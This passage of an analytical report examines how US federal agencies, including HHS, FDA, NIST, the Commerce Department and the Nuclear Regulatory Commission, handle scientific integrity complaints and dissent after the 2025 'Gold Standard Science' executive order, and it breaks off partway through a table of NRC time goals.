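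Barbati-Dajches also found that policies had disappeared from their usual web addresses at the Department of Transportation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and NIH. A missing page does not always mean that an agency has no policy, since the FDA issued a new one in August 2025. NIH lost its own policy in the spring, before the order, because the health department objected to its language on diversity. According to Scientific American, NIH was to follow the department's policy instead.

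Presidents can reverse each other's scientific integrity rules because Congress has never passed the Scientific Integrity Act. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a new version in 2026, the first in the Senate in seven years.

### What the order promises dissenters

The passage on dissent is one sentence long. When agencies update their policies, they "should ensure" that the policies encourage open discussion, allow for dissent, and protect employees from attempts to "prevent or deter consideration of alternative scientific opinions".

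The order uses "should" for this instruction to agency heads and "shall" for the surrounding ones, so it is weaker than the requirement CEI describes. The provision is still more prominent than the half sentence in Biden's memorandum.

The protection is also limited to attempts to stop an opinion from being considered. The order does not mention retaliation against someone whose opinion has already been considered. If the battery scientist's managers read the objection, rejected it and then moved the scientist to another project, the scientist would have to argue that the transfer deters other people from raising objections.

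The order also leaves unclear whose opinions count as "alternative". A junior scientist who disputes a manager's figure holds such an opinion, but so might a political appointee, also an agency employee, who wants the agency to consider a theory that nearly all of its scientists reject. A scientist who refused to spend time on that theory, or called it discredited, might then be accused of deterring consideration of it. The text supports both readings, and the official who enforces the order will often choose between them.

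The order's sentence on dissent sets out no procedure for dissenters to follow. OSTP's 2023 model policy at least encouraged them to write down their reasons and gave them a way to reach the decision maker. Under the 2025 order, an agency could probably comply by stating that it welcomes dissent.

### Political appointees as judges

Section 7 requires each agency head to set up a process for alleged violations under the direction of a "senior appointee". This is someone whom the president appointed, someone acting in such a post, or a noncareer member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers. The process works as follows:

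1. The appointee oversees the evaluation of alleged violations of the order and of other agency policies on scientific information.
2. If there was a violation, the agency takes measures to correct the information, in line with the Information Quality Act, a statute on the quality of what agencies publish.
3. The appointee may refer the matter to human resources for discipline, but only to the extent that it also violates the agency's own policies.

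Unless another law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to deal with such allegations.

The limit on discipline will weaken as a safeguard over time because the order also directs agencies to update their policies to implement the tenets. Once an agency has done so, most violations of the order will also violate agency policy. The order sets no penalties, so the ordinary rules on federal employment apply, including the statutory protections for whistleblowers.

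The best-known case against section 7 is David Michaels and Wendy Wagner's article in *Science*. AIP quotes their view that the order "officially empowers political appointees". According to *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*, The Daily Climate's summary of their article, scientists could be disciplined or dismissed for dissenting from political directives.

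The order gives agencies a way to punish dissent, though it does not make dissent an offense. An official could accuse a scientist of being overly precautionary or of understating uncertainty, an appointee could uphold the accusation, and the case would go to human resources. The order permits each step as long as the agency's own policy contains the same rule. The critics are right about the risk, but several people would have to act in bad faith, or at least with poor judgment, for this to happen.

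Senior appointees are responsible only for alleged violations. The whistleblower support group PEER overstated their role when it said in a press release on the OSTP guidance that they would make all decisions on the "evaluation of all scientific and technological information". Those words come from a provision that requires employees to base their evaluations on the tenets. PEER is right that the appointees need no scientific expertise and that there is no provision for appeal. An appointee "may consult" officials with such expertise when setting up the process, but has no duty to consult anyone when deciding a case.

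Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, has defended the arrangement as democratic. In an op-ed that AIP quotes, he wrote that appointees who represent the people should "help direct and coordinate" research that taxpayers support. This is a good argument for letting appointees set priorities, such as whether the government should keep testing batteries. It doesn't support letting them decide whether four batteries were damaged in shipping, because winning an election gives an administration no special insight into factual questions.

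A better defense is that appointees have the authority to act. The Hurricane Dorian case showed that career integrity officers could do little about violations by senior officials, while an appointee with the agency head's backing can order a correction. But political officials gave the instructions in the Dorian case, so under the 2025 order a complaint about them would have gone to another political official.

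The director of the Office of Management and Budget can waive any of the order's requirements for good cause. Agency heads decide how far, if at all, the order applies to work on national security, homeland security, military affairs and foreign affairs.

### Written policies before and after

The *Scientific Integrity Policy of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, finalized in September 2024 and updated in March 2025, is a good example of the policies agencies had before the order. The Department of Justice wrote its policy in September 2025 to comply with the order, and that policy replaced all of the department's earlier ones.

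| Subject | HHS, March 2025 | Justice, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing, delaying or altering findings | Banned "for political purposes" | Banned "for inappropriate purposes" |
| Oversight | A senior career official and a council of career staff | A senior appointee |
| Differing opinions | Suggested steps: talk to colleagues, consult a manager, ask an integrity official for help | A commitment to have mechanisms, with no steps |
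| Appeals | Open to both the complainant and the accused | No provision |
| Public reporting | Yearly number and outcome of investigations and appeals | Information "as appropriate" |

The departments do different work, so not every difference between their policies is due to the order. The Justice Department mainly litigates, and its policy has several exceptions for legal work. The order required putting an appointee in charge of enforcement, but it did not require removing the word "political".

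The Department of Justice policy also does not apply where it conflicts with other department policies. This exception is large, because the department could override a scientific integrity rule by adopting a different policy. But the policy commits the department to protecting staff from retaliation for complying with it, and it lists the whistleblower laws that apply. It also adopts the order's sentence on dissent almost word for word.

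The order had little visible effect on HHS's main policy for almost a year. In April 2026 the HHS website still presented the 2024 policy as current, including its ban on interference, its council of career staff and its section on differing opinions. The department revised the policy shortly before then or later that year. According to its annual report, the revision supports publishing raw data and code, registering study plans in advance, using control groups and reporting negative results.

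The annual report mentions no changes to the clauses on interference, differing opinions or appeals, and it says the council is still operating. This suggests that HHS added the tenets to its existing policy and left most of the rest unchanged, although a report meant to highlight achievements might well leave out any deletions.

The older policy also had weaknesses. PEER and other watchdog groups had complained that the department's update under Biden left gaps that political appointees could use to silence scientists.

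The FDA, part of HHS, shows how much freedom the order leaves agencies. Under the policy it adopted in August 2025, the senior appointee is the principal deputy commissioner, but the Office of Scientific Integrity, created in 2009, handles the cases (FDA, 2025). Staff can report a concern anonymously. The office sends the concern to an existing procedure, such as the one for scientific disputes, if that procedure can resolve it. Otherwise, the office first tries to settle it informally. If that fails, the person who reported it can ask for a panel of three FDA staff with no stake in the outcome. The panel makes a written recommendation, and the commissioner decides.

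This is much better than the minimum the order requires. People who understand the science examine the complaint before an appointee rules on it, and the policy forbids reprisals against those who report concerns. It also tells staff they can still use other legal routes. But only the person who reported the concern can ask for the panel. A scientist whose work is the subject of the complaint has no equivalent right, whereas the HHS policy of March 2025 allowed both sides to appeal.

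### How agencies have used it

The clearest documented uses of the order so far concern public information. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) report in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* that agencies have cited the order to justify removing scientific information from public view. In June 2025 NOAA closed climate.gov, its main public website on climate science, and cited the order in a banner. None of the nine tenets calls for closing a website, and the tenet on transparency supports keeping such information public.

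The Union of Concerned Scientists counts what it calls attacks on science. Barbati-Dajches reports a total of 327 when Trump signed the order and 574 by the end of April 2026. If the count began with his inauguration, the pace fell from about 80 a month before the order to about 22 a month after it. The group decides what to include, and many of the incidents are unrelated to the order, so the figures cannot show that the order made interference more common.

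The order also requires agencies to review regulations, guidance and scientific evaluations from Biden's four years and bring them into line with it, but requires no such review for other periods. The Trump administration's own report on children's health, which appeared at about the same time as the order, contained garbled references and invented studies, according to the Star Tribune's *Why Trump’s push for ‘gold-standard science’ has researchers alarmed*. Cabinet officials and political appointees had written the report. Members of Congress argued in the Office of Rep. Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) that the order "cloaks political interference in the language of pro-science reform".

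There is no well-known case of an agency disciplining a scientist under section 7, or of a dissenter winning a hearing under the order. The lack of known discipline cases is weak evidence that there are none, because agencies rarely publicize personnel matters and scientists who expect trouble may keep quiet. The FDA tracks how many people request formal adjudication under its new policy, but the HHS annual report for 2026 does not give the number.

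## How NIST and the Commerce Department handle scientific integrity complaints

A NIST scientist's complaint about interference falls under two sets of rules, one from NIST and one from the Commerce Department. NIST normally handles complaints about its own staff. The department handles complaints in bureaus that have no procedure, and it sends its inspector general complaints about people who work directly for the Secretary. Neither NIST nor the department has a known procedure for scientists who disagree about a result without accusing anyone.

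### Which rules are in force

NIST adopted a scientific integrity policy in 2011. The working rules are in NIST Order 5101.00, which took effect in January 2013, and the steps for handling a complaint are in a separate document, PR 5101.01. The 2019 version of the order was five pages long, consisted mostly of principles, and did not mention a scientific integrity officer. The March 2024 version is 17 pages and closely follows Biden's memorandum and the 2023 framework.

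| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 12, 2024 | NIST issues version 3 of Order 5101.00 |
| January 15, 2025 | The Commerce Department issues its first order on scientific integrity, DAO 216-23 |
| January 30, 2025 | NIST cuts some wording from its order to comply with a new executive order, "Defending Women" |
| May 23, 2025 | The White House order on Gold Standard Science brings back the policies of January 19, 2021 |
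| June 4, 2025 | NOAA reinstates its older order |
| August 22, 2025 | The department reports that it has paused DAO 216-23 |
| August 19, 2026 | A new version of DAO 216-23 takes effect |

In its plan for carrying out the White House order, the Department of Commerce (2025) singled out two features of its own paused order, which required every bureau to have a scientific integrity officer and applied diversity and inclusion rules to hiring scientists and producing data. The department expected to replace that order by the end of 2025 but missed the date by almost eight months.

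The new version of DAO 216-23 provides that part of the text will remain in effect if the department revises or rescinds DAO 216-23, which makes no sense within that order. The drafters probably copied the passage from the companion order on Gold Standard Science, DAO 216-27, which the Department of Commerce lists under the same date. If so, the same officer presumably oversees both orders.

It is less clear which rules NIST itself now follows. NIST's policy on January 19, 2021, was its 2019 order, whose text is consistent with the vague, reverted policy that Barbati-Dajches found at NIST. But in August 2025 NIST's website still named a scientific integrity officer and invited staff to contact her. That month, in its chapter of the department's plan, NIST reported that it was updating its directives to include the nine tenets of Gold Standard Science. No updated order appears to be public.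 The 2024 order is therefore the fullest guide to how NIST handles complaints, but it may not be in force.

### A complaint under the department's order

Suppose the battery team works in a Commerce bureau with no complaint procedure. The director has cut the number of failures from six to two because the manufacturer complained, and a scientist on the team wants to report it. Under the Department of Commerce order of 2026, the case would run like this:

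1. The scientist writes to the department's scientific integrity officer. The complaint should name the director and set out the facts, the documents and any witnesses. It should also disclose any conflict of interest and whether the scientist has complained elsewhere.
2. Within 14 days the officer decides whether the complaint falls under the order and warrants an investigation. If it does not, the officer closes the case and explains why to both the scientist and the director.
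3. If it does, the officer picks five department employees as a committee. They are a senior official as chair, a lawyer from the general counsel's office and three experts in the subject, at least one of whom should come from another bureau.
4. The committee has 120 days to investigate.
5. It then has 30 days to report, and at least three of the five members must agree with the findings.
6. The officer has seven days to make the final decision and recommend any discipline or correction.
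7. The officer refers the director to a supervisor in the bureau, which follows its usual personnel procedures.

The time limits add up to 171 days, but the process can take longer because the order sets no deadline for choosing the committee, and the 120 days start only once the committee is formed. The order also sets no deadline for discipline.

The committee is the best feature of this process. Three of its five members must understand the science, which is more expertise than the White House order requires, and the officer who chooses the members cannot serve on it. But all five work for the department, and the same officer makes the final decision. The order does not require the officer to follow the committee's findings or give reasons for departing from them. It allows, but does not require, the removal of a member found to have a conflict of interest.

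The Secretary must designate a senior employee as the officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. If the Secretary designates nobody, the Deputy Secretary or a stand-in does the job. The order does not specify whether the officer should be a career employee or a political appointee.

The accused gets somewhat better treatment than the complainant. Both can propose witnesses, but the committee must explain in its report why it rejected a line of inquiry only if the accused suggested it. A disciplined employee can file a grievance, while the order provides no appeal for a complainant whose case fails.

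The order's confidentiality clause, which matters to anyone worried about retaliation, limits who may learn the names of complainants, witnesses and the accused, but only for investigations. A complaint that the officer closes in the first 14 days never becomes an investigation, so the order does not clearly protect the complainant's name, although the accused still learns that somebody complained. After a full investigation, the clause stops protecting the findings once the officer makes a final decision.

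The order states that it does not override employees' rights under whistleblower law, but it does not itself ban retaliation. It also sets no standard of proof for scientific integrity violations, although the government-wide policy of 2000 sets one for research misconduct.

### When NIST decides

Most of these steps would not apply at NIST. Where a bureau has an established procedure, the department's order requires bureau staff to use it, and the bureau investigates and decides. The bureau must also send the department's officer a confidential report on all allegations twice a year.

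Under NIST's 2024 order, the process begins with the agency's own scientific integrity officer. Staff can ask for advice before deciding whether to complain, and people can report violations they neither witnessed nor were involved in. The officer makes an initial assessment and oversees any investigation. The associate director for laboratory programs, who is also NIST's chief science officer, then decides the case or hands it to another executive with relevant expertise. The order leaves the detailed steps to PR 5101.01.

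This means a scientist decides a scientific question, which is an advantage over the department's process. But the officer isn't independent of the associate director, who makes the decision, appoints the officer, supervises the officer's work and runs the laboratory programs from which many complaints would come. The order offers some protection against pressure by barring NIST's leaders from changing the substance of the officer's annual report before its release and requiring the director to respect the officer's independence.

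Allegations of research misconduct follow a separate process run by the same two people. NIST's *Responsible Conduct of Research* (2024) allows staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to discuss it with the officer informally, anonymously or as a hypothetical case. It bars retaliation against complainants, witnesses and committee members, and requires the officer to make reasonable efforts to restore the position and reputation of anyone who suffers retaliation. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Quick Guide to the NOAA Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) refers scientists who want advice from outside the government to the fund's free, confidential consultations.

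NIST refers misconduct cases against its associates to their home institutions rather than judging them itself. Associates are the guest researchers, contractors and others who work at NIST without being federal employees, and they make up more than half of the people there. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024) reports that a staff database in 2023 listed 4,646 associates and 3,416 federal employees. The department's order treats outsiders similarly, working through the contracting or grants officer. An employer that depends on NIST for work may want to satisfy its client, but it may also know little about the experiment.

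### Complaints about people at the top

The people who run NIST's ordinary complaint process work for NIST's leaders, so the 2024 order requires NIST to refer any allegation involving leadership in the Director's Office to the department's officer or to a suitable outside organization. The chief science officer or the scientific integrity officer makes the referral. The order does not specify what happens if the complaint is about the chief science officer, who would otherwise decide it.

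If an allegation concerns someone directly supervised by the office of the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, the department's officer must refer it to the department's inspector general. The NIST director is also an under secretary of commerce, so a complaint about the director could go from NIST to the department's officer and then to the inspector general. The inspector general is the most independent official in this process, but the order sends the matter there only "for review". It sets no deadline and does not specify who should act on the result. The referral rule covers people who work for the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary but does not mention those two officials themselves.

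The White House order also calls for a senior political appointee to be in charge of evaluating alleged violations. In the 2025 plan, NOAA promised an appointee-led process as the "sole and exclusive mechanism". NIST's chapter of the plan does not mention such a process, and NIST's 2024 order gives the decision to someone it describes as a senior career employee. Under the department's 2026 order, a bureau may keep its own procedure only if that procedure does not conflict with the White House order. The department's officer has to check for conflicts and could reasonably conclude that NIST must put an appointee in charge.

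### What each text protects

Complaint procedures are less useful when the underlying rules do not cover the problem. NIST's orders contain much more than the Commerce Department's on interference, communication and professional opinions.

| Subject | NIST, 2019 | NIST, 2024 | Commerce, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Suppressing, altering or concealing valid research violates scientific integrity, with some exceptions | Bans political interference and inappropriate influence, from the design of research to its reporting | No specific clause |
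| Talking about results | Supports "unfettered communication" with the media and public, within department policy | Allows it in an official role and bans censorship and unreasonable delay in clearance | No clause; refers to a 2008 order on public communications |
| Professional opinions | No specific clause | Managers may not coerce scientists into changing them | No clause |
| Retaliation | Bans retribution against people who raise concerns about NIST's science | Protects those who complain in good faith from prohibited personnel practices | Preserves rights under whistleblower law |
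| Reporting of cases | No provision | Yearly public count of inquiries, investigations and appeals | Confidential reports from bureaus twice a year |
| Resolving a differing scientific opinion | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |

The 2024 NIST order is better than the 2019 order in some respects but not all. Under the 2019 text, a scientist had to show that someone had suppressed, distorted or altered valid research and that none of the listed exceptions applied, such as a contract signed before the research began. The 2024 definition apparently requires more, because NIST dropped an "or" from the federal wording. If NIST has gone back to the 2019 order, a scientist with a clear case of suppression may have lost little, but one whose manager is pressing for a change of professional opinion has lost the only clause that explicitly mentions such pressure.

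NOAA's order (2024), issued eleven days before NIST's, kept the "or", which suggests that NIST dropped it by mistake. NOAA went further than NIST by banning suppression, which included discrediting an analysis or penalizing a scientist for unfavorable data. It also counted interference as a form of scientific misconduct, so an official who interfered could face the same process as one who fabricated data. NOAA gave up these provisions in June 2025, when it returned to its older order.

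An apparently older copy of NIST's scientific integrity web page listed protection from inappropriate influence among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. By August 2025 NIST had removed that sentence, but the page still called for research free from political allegiances that are not essential to science.

None of the three orders would help a scientist who merely thinks the battery team was wrong to exclude four failures. NIST's 2024 order comes closest, promising ways to resolve disputes, but only those about whether an interview or other public communication should go ahead. Scientists may also review the scientific content of a document that relies heavily on their research, names them as an author or represents their opinion. A co-author of the battery report could use this review to object, but a colleague from another laboratory could not. Nobody is required to answer an objection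 from either scientist.

Two other documents might have filled the gap. PR 5101.01 probably does not, since both its title and NIST's order describe it as a procedure for alleged violations. The department's January 2025 order may have copied the clause on differing scientific opinions from the 2023 model policy, which was still White House guidance at the time. But the department had paused the order by August 2025 and has since replaced it, so employees cannot rely on it now.

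### How NIST staff have used the process

NIST's public record covers June 2022 to September 2024. In those 28 months, the scientific integrity officer received eight concerns and questions from a workforce of about 8,000, and none led to a finding of a violation.

In the first 16 months, Andrews and Zwolak counted two questions about procedure and one allegation. The officer dismissed the allegation because it was a difference of scientific opinion, not a violation of scientific integrity. The officer read the rules correctly, but the dismissal is also the clearest evidence of a gap in them, because NIST had no procedure for technical disagreements. The report does not describe what became of the dispute.

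In a second report with the same title, from December 2024, Andrews and Zwolak listed five concerns for fiscal year 2024:

| Number | Concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Undue influence, in the form of delayed approvals | The delays were unrelated to undue influence |
| 2 | Questions of authorship | Consultation and guidance |
| 1 | Possible plagiarism | Dismissed as honest error, with extra training for the whole work section |

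Andrews was the scientific integrity officer, so she is describing cases she handled. That same year, NIST moved its program for clearing publications into the office she directs. If the two complaints about delayed approvals involved publications, which the report does not specify, she may have been judging the work of her own office. The descriptions are too brief for anyone outside NIST to check whether she decided the cases well.

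A May 2023 staff survey that Andrews and Zwolak reported suggests an explanation for the eight contacts in 28 months other than NIST having very few problems, though that is also possible.

 

Half of respondents had not known that NIST had a scientific integrity policy, and only a quarter had read it. Almost three-quarters did not know how to report a problem. The order NIST issued the following year makes reporting a duty.

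More than 90 percent of respondents would have felt comfortable making a report. About 71 percent would have gone to their supervisor and only about 16 percent to the scientific integrity officer, so the officer's count probably leaves out many concerns. Of the 29 people who wrote in a different answer, seven would have told no one or did not feel comfortable reporting. Some feared the consequences, and one had seen NIST ignore several reports of misconduct.

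The answers about dissent were fairly encouraging:

- About three-quarters agreed that they could openly express scientific opinions about NIST's work, in their official role, without fear of retaliation.
- More than 85 percent agreed that scientists were protected from intimidation or coercion to alter data or findings.
- Only 46 percent agreed that their managers consistently stood behind staff who took defensible but controversial positions. Almost 35 percent had no basis to judge, and about 7 percent disagreed.
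- About 80 percent believed they had the right to review, correct and approve the scientific content of documents based on their work. The 2024 order promises only the option to review.

The third answer is probably the most informative for someone considering dissent, because people can believe they are free to speak without ever having tested it. The large share who could not judge suggests that many had never seen a manager face such a case.

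All of these figures come from a small, unrepresentative group. The 406 respondents made up 10.9 percent of NIST's federal employees and 0.7 percent of its associates, and more than a third had worked there for over 20 years. Long-serving federal staff have the most job security and have had the most time to learn the rules, so awareness may well be lower among everyone else, and the survey provides almost no information about associates. One respondent complained that associates had to add a federal employee as coauthor regardless of that person's contribution. In ten of the 80 general comments on the policy, respondents alleged that NIST had unwritten rules that contradicted it.

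NIST prepared a new survey in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). It repeats the questions about retaliation and support from managers, so the results could show whether confidence has changed since 2023. Respondents can now select "I do not feel comfortable reporting" instead of writing it in. Ten new questions test whether staff understand the tenets of Gold Standard Science, but none covers whether they have ever had a scientific disagreement that NIST failed to resolve. Neither the results nor an annual report for fiscal year 2025 appears to be public.

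### The Hurricane Dorian complaint

The department's best-known complaint was brought under NOAA's rules and showed how far up the chain of command such rules apply. On September 1, 2019, President Trump included Alabama among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham promptly told the public that Alabama would not be affected. Five days later, NOAA issued an unsigned statement disavowing the Birmingham office's message. Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist, and Representative Paul Tonko were among those who complained that the statement violated NOAA's scientific integrity policy.

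In 2020, the National Academy of Public Administration found violations by Neil Jacobs, then the acting head of NOAA, and Julie Kay Roberts, then its communications director. Neither was punished, and Jacobs became NOAA's administrator in Trump's second term.

To keep the decision away from interested parties, NOAA's *Procedural Handbook* (2012) required a senior official with no earlier involvement in the case to make the final determination. The official also had to be outside the line office chain of command of both the complainant and the accused. If a forecaster accuses a laboratory manager, for example, an official from another part of NOAA can decide. The rule works badly when the accused runs the agency, because every official senior enough to decide is a subordinate.

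NOAA's policy did not apply to the Commerce Department officials who had pressed for the statement. Even the broader 2024 version covered only NOAA's employees, contractors, grant recipients and research partners. The department had no order on scientific integrity in 2019, and NIST's order of that year cites only a departmental memo from 2012. The inspector general examined the department's role, but an inspector general only reports on misconduct, and the department's leaders decide on discipline.

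The 2026 order closes part of this gap because it applies to political appointees throughout the department. A complaint about the Secretary's aides would now go to the inspector general, whose findings on the Dorian statement led to no penalty. The complaint would also be harder to argue, since the order does not define interference. If NOAA has carried out its 2025 plan, a political appointee there would oversee the part of the complaint about the agency's own officials.

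## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion procedure works

Unlike NIST and the Commerce Department, the NRC has a procedure for employees who think the agency is wrong but do not accuse anyone of misconduct. An employee files a differing professional opinion (DPO), a panel of knowledgeable colleagues reviews it, and a senior manager has to answer in writing. Under its July 2023 rules, the agency aimed to finish within 135 business days, or about six months. In March 2026 it cut the goal to between 11 and 21 business days. It will probably struggle to meet that goal in complex cases without dropping some of the steps that made the procedure thorough.

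### How the program developed

The program goes back to the NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, a draft the agency released for comment around 1980. The draft made dissent both a right and a duty of employees. The agency promised to judge each differing opinion on its merits, pursue it to a resolution, and publish the employee's statement with the agency's final response.

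By 1987 the process had become slow and required a lot of documentation, and a review panel recommended simplifying it. The NRC then added an informal first stage. An employee first filed a "differing professional view" and, if that did not settle the matter, a "differing professional opinion".

The change did not simplify much. A later panel of five senior managers and a union representative examined 47 case files and interviewed people who had filed or reviewed cases. According to the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), the first stage often took as much time and paperwork as the second, so employees in effect went through a formal process twice. Nobody was in charge of the program as a whole, and filers complained most often that they heard little while their cases were pending. The panel concluded that the real informal stage is the conversation an employee has with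 colleagues and supervisors before filing anything.

The NRC (2004) followed most of this advice in a May 2004 directive. It abolished the first stage, gave the program a manager, and replaced the second round of review with a written appeal to top management. The 2023 rules kept this structure and did not restore the original promise to publish every case. The 2002 panel had feared that routine publication would discourage people from filing, and since 2004 the agency has considered releasing a file only if the employee asks or someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.

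### Three routes for a disagreement

NRC staff should first take a disagreement to their supervisor or to the managers responsible for the position they dispute. These conversations have no time limit, and nobody has to keep notes. If talking fails, an employee has three routes:

| | Open door policy | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any work-related concern | A draft document still under staff review | A position the agency has already established |
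| Who can use it | Any employee | Mainly employees who wrote, contributed to or are reviewing the draft | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who responds | Any supervisor or manager the employee approaches | Usually the senior executive above the manager who will sign the document | The head of the office or region that issued the document, after a panel's review |

The open door policy is the broadest of the three and essentially lets employees take a concern to managers above their supervisor. The other two produce a written record.

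Non-concurrence builds on the way the NRC clears documents. Before a document goes out, the staff responsible for its content sign to show that they concur. An employee who will not sign can file a non-concurrence under Management Directive 10.158, which the NRC (2020) last revised in November 2020, as far as public records show. It works like this:

1. The employee tells the supervisor and the manager who will sign the document, and then normally has five business days to submit a form with the reasons, the effect on the agency's mission and any proposed alternatives.
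2. The supervisor adds comments and may also refuse to concur.
3. A coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, consults the others involved and writes an evaluation.
4. The form goes back, with the document, to everyone on the sign-off list. Colleagues who have already signed may withdraw their concurrence.
5. A senior executive approves the response, and the manager then signs the document.

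A major advantage of non-concurrence is that, except in rare circumstances, the manager cannot issue the document until the evaluation is complete. The 2020 directive sets no time limit for a non-concurrence. The schedule depends on the document's due date, but managers should extend that date where necessary and may not hold the employee responsible for the delay.

The review is not very independent, however. The executive who approves the response is directly above the manager who wants to issue the document, and either picks the coordinator or takes that role. Nobody has to write an evaluation unless the employee requests one on the form. An employee can instead ask to be removed from the sign-off list, but that does not count as a non-concurrence or start the procedure, so someone who wants the disagreement on record needs to file the form.

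If the battery report were an NRC document, a scientist reviewing the draft could non-concur over the four excluded failures, and the agency would normally have to respond before publishing. A scientist in another laboratory who first saw the report after publication could file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Someone whose non-concurrence is rejected can also file a DPO on the same grounds after the document is published.

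### Who can file a DPO, and about what

Management Directive 10.159, as approved in July 2023, defines a DPO as a position that differs from an established "technical, legal, or policy position" related to the agency's mission (NRC, 2023). A position counts as established once it appears in a signed and dated official record.

The procedure covers disagreements about policy as well as technical matters, so an NRC engineer who thinks a safety margin is both miscalculated and too generous to industry can raise both objections in the same DPO.

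Managers, staff, contractors and subcontractors can file a differing professional opinion. Commissioners cannot, nor can employees on limited appointments whose work is confidential or involves making policy. Lawyers who represent the agency in a case cannot file about the issues in that case.

The procedure excludes several kinds of issue:

- positions still under review by the staff or the Commission
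- grievances, personnel appeals and collective bargaining
- matters that a law or government-wide regulation governs
- allegations of fraud, waste, misconduct, mismanagement or reprisal, which go to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower complaints
- issues that have already been through the program, unless there is significant new information
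- anything outside the NRC's jurisdiction or unrelated to its mission

The NRC's DPO program excludes misconduct, whereas the Commerce Department's complaint procedure starts with an accusation. NRC employees must take accusations elsewhere, and the instructions for the DPO form ask them to avoid using people's names.

### What the form must contain

The employee writes the DPO on a standard form, NRC Form 680, and sends it to the Differing Views Program Manager, who runs the program from the Office of Enforcement. The form must include:

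- a summary of the agency's position, with its date and the document that contains it
- the employee's own view, how it differs, and possible alternatives
- the safety or security significance of the issue and the likely consequences if the agency does not change its position
- a rating of high, medium or low for each of three things: the importance of prompt action, safety significance and complexity
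- whether the issue bears on a decision pending before the Commission
- who took part in earlier discussions of the issue and roughly when, or why no discussion was possible
- the expertise needed to review the issue, and the names of possible panel members in order of preference, unless the employee prefers not to suggest any
- supporting documents, or references to them
- whether the employee wants the agency to consider releasing the file to the public

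Preparing the form takes a lot of work, but some of that work helps employees be specific. The battery scientist would have to estimate what follows if the agency keeps the lower failure rate and propose what it should publish instead, rather than just write that the shipping damage looked doubtful. Employees may prepare the form during working hours, but they have to agree with their supervisor on how much time to spend, which could be awkward if the supervisor helped write the disputed position.

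An employee who does not want to be identified can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the program manager, who files it as a surrogate and passes messages back and forth. Because the surrogate knows who the employee is, the submission does not count as anonymous. The program does not accept anonymous submissions, but may refer them to investigators or the agency's allegations staff.

The protection is limited because the NRC promises only reasonable efforts in its directive, and the records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In a small technical group, colleagues might also recognize whose argument it is, especially if the same person had raised it in meetings for months, as the rules on informal discussion encourage.

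### Screening and rapid resolution

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement decide whether to accept the DPO, normally within 10 business days. They can ask the "Tiger Team", a group of experts from across the agency, to judge whether the issue is a repeat, how significant and complex it is, and who might sit on a panel. If they reject the DPO, they must explain why and suggest other routes. Under the 2023 directive, the employee cannot appeal this rejection, although an employee whose non-concurrence is rejected can take the matter to the director of the Office of Enforcement.

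The program manager may then try "rapid resolution," usually a meeting between the employee and the manager who would decide the case, sometimes with technical staff or lawyers present. The goal is to finish within 10 business days of screening, though the two steps can overlap. If the employee and the manager agree on a solution and the employee withdraws the DPO, the case closes. Otherwise it goes to a panel.

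Withdrawing a DPO this way can save both sides months, and an employee who gets the report corrected may not care about the rest of the procedure. But withdrawal makes it harder for other people to learn about the issue, because the agency keeps the file for internal use and doesn't post it on the program's internal website, where employees can see the outcome of completed cases.

### The panel

The program manager sets up a panel together with the director of the Office of Enforcement, the manager who will decide the case and the employee. The goal is to do so within 10 business days. A panel normally has three members, one of them from the employee's list if the employee provided one. The rules on the other members are meant to keep out people with a stake in the answer:

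- The chair must be a senior executive or senior-level advisor, normally from a different office than the one handling the case.
- The chair can never be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's own supervisor, and no member should have authority over the employee.
- As far as possible, no member should have helped to form the disputed position.
- All members need the knowledge to evaluate the DPO and enough time to do so.

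The executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official, must approve any departure from these rules. There is no panel if the manager who would decide the case completely agrees with the employee.

The panel first meets the employee and drafts a short summary of the issues. The employee can comment on the draft, and the panel and the employee try to agree on the text. If the employee does not respond within 10 business days, the panel can proceed using the original form. The agreed summary sets the scope of the review, and adding an issue requires approval from the director of the Office of Enforcement and the deciding manager.

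This step addresses old complaints from both sides. Some filers told the 2002 review panel that their cases had not addressed all the issues they raised, while panel members said the issues kept changing during the review. An agreed text makes it hard for a panel to answer an easier question than the one the employee asked, or for the employee to keep adding new ones.

The panel can then examine records, interview people and ask other offices for help. For highly specialized questions, it can consult the NRC's standing advisory committees or outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories. The employee's qualifications and possible motives should play no part in the review. This is better than the test of motives that the White House's 2022 report suggested, because the strength of an argument about failed batteries depends on its evidence, regardless of who makes it.

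The panel aims to complete its report within 75 business days of the memorandum that creates the panel. The report must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow the reasoning, and the employee should receive a copy.

### The decision and the appeal

The report is advisory. The director of the office or administrator of the region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, but can delegate it to a deputy. The official has 30 business days to send the employee a memorandum with the decision, the reasons and any follow-up actions. The office must then set completion dates for those actions and keep the employee informed.

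The manager who decides therefore often runs the office whose work the employee is challenging. This is practical because that manager can order the office to change the document. But it is also the weakest point in the procedure, because agreeing with the employee may mean admitting a mistake by the manager's own staff. The panel's report reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The manager can reject the panel's advice, but has to explain the decision in a file that also contains the report.

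An employee who is dissatisfied with the decision has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision and cannot raise new issues. The manager who made the decision submits a written statement of views. The executive director for operations then decides the appeal, or the Commission does for offices that report directly to it. Neither has to convene a new panel, and their decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

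These are the time goals in the NRC directive of 2023:

| Step | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 |
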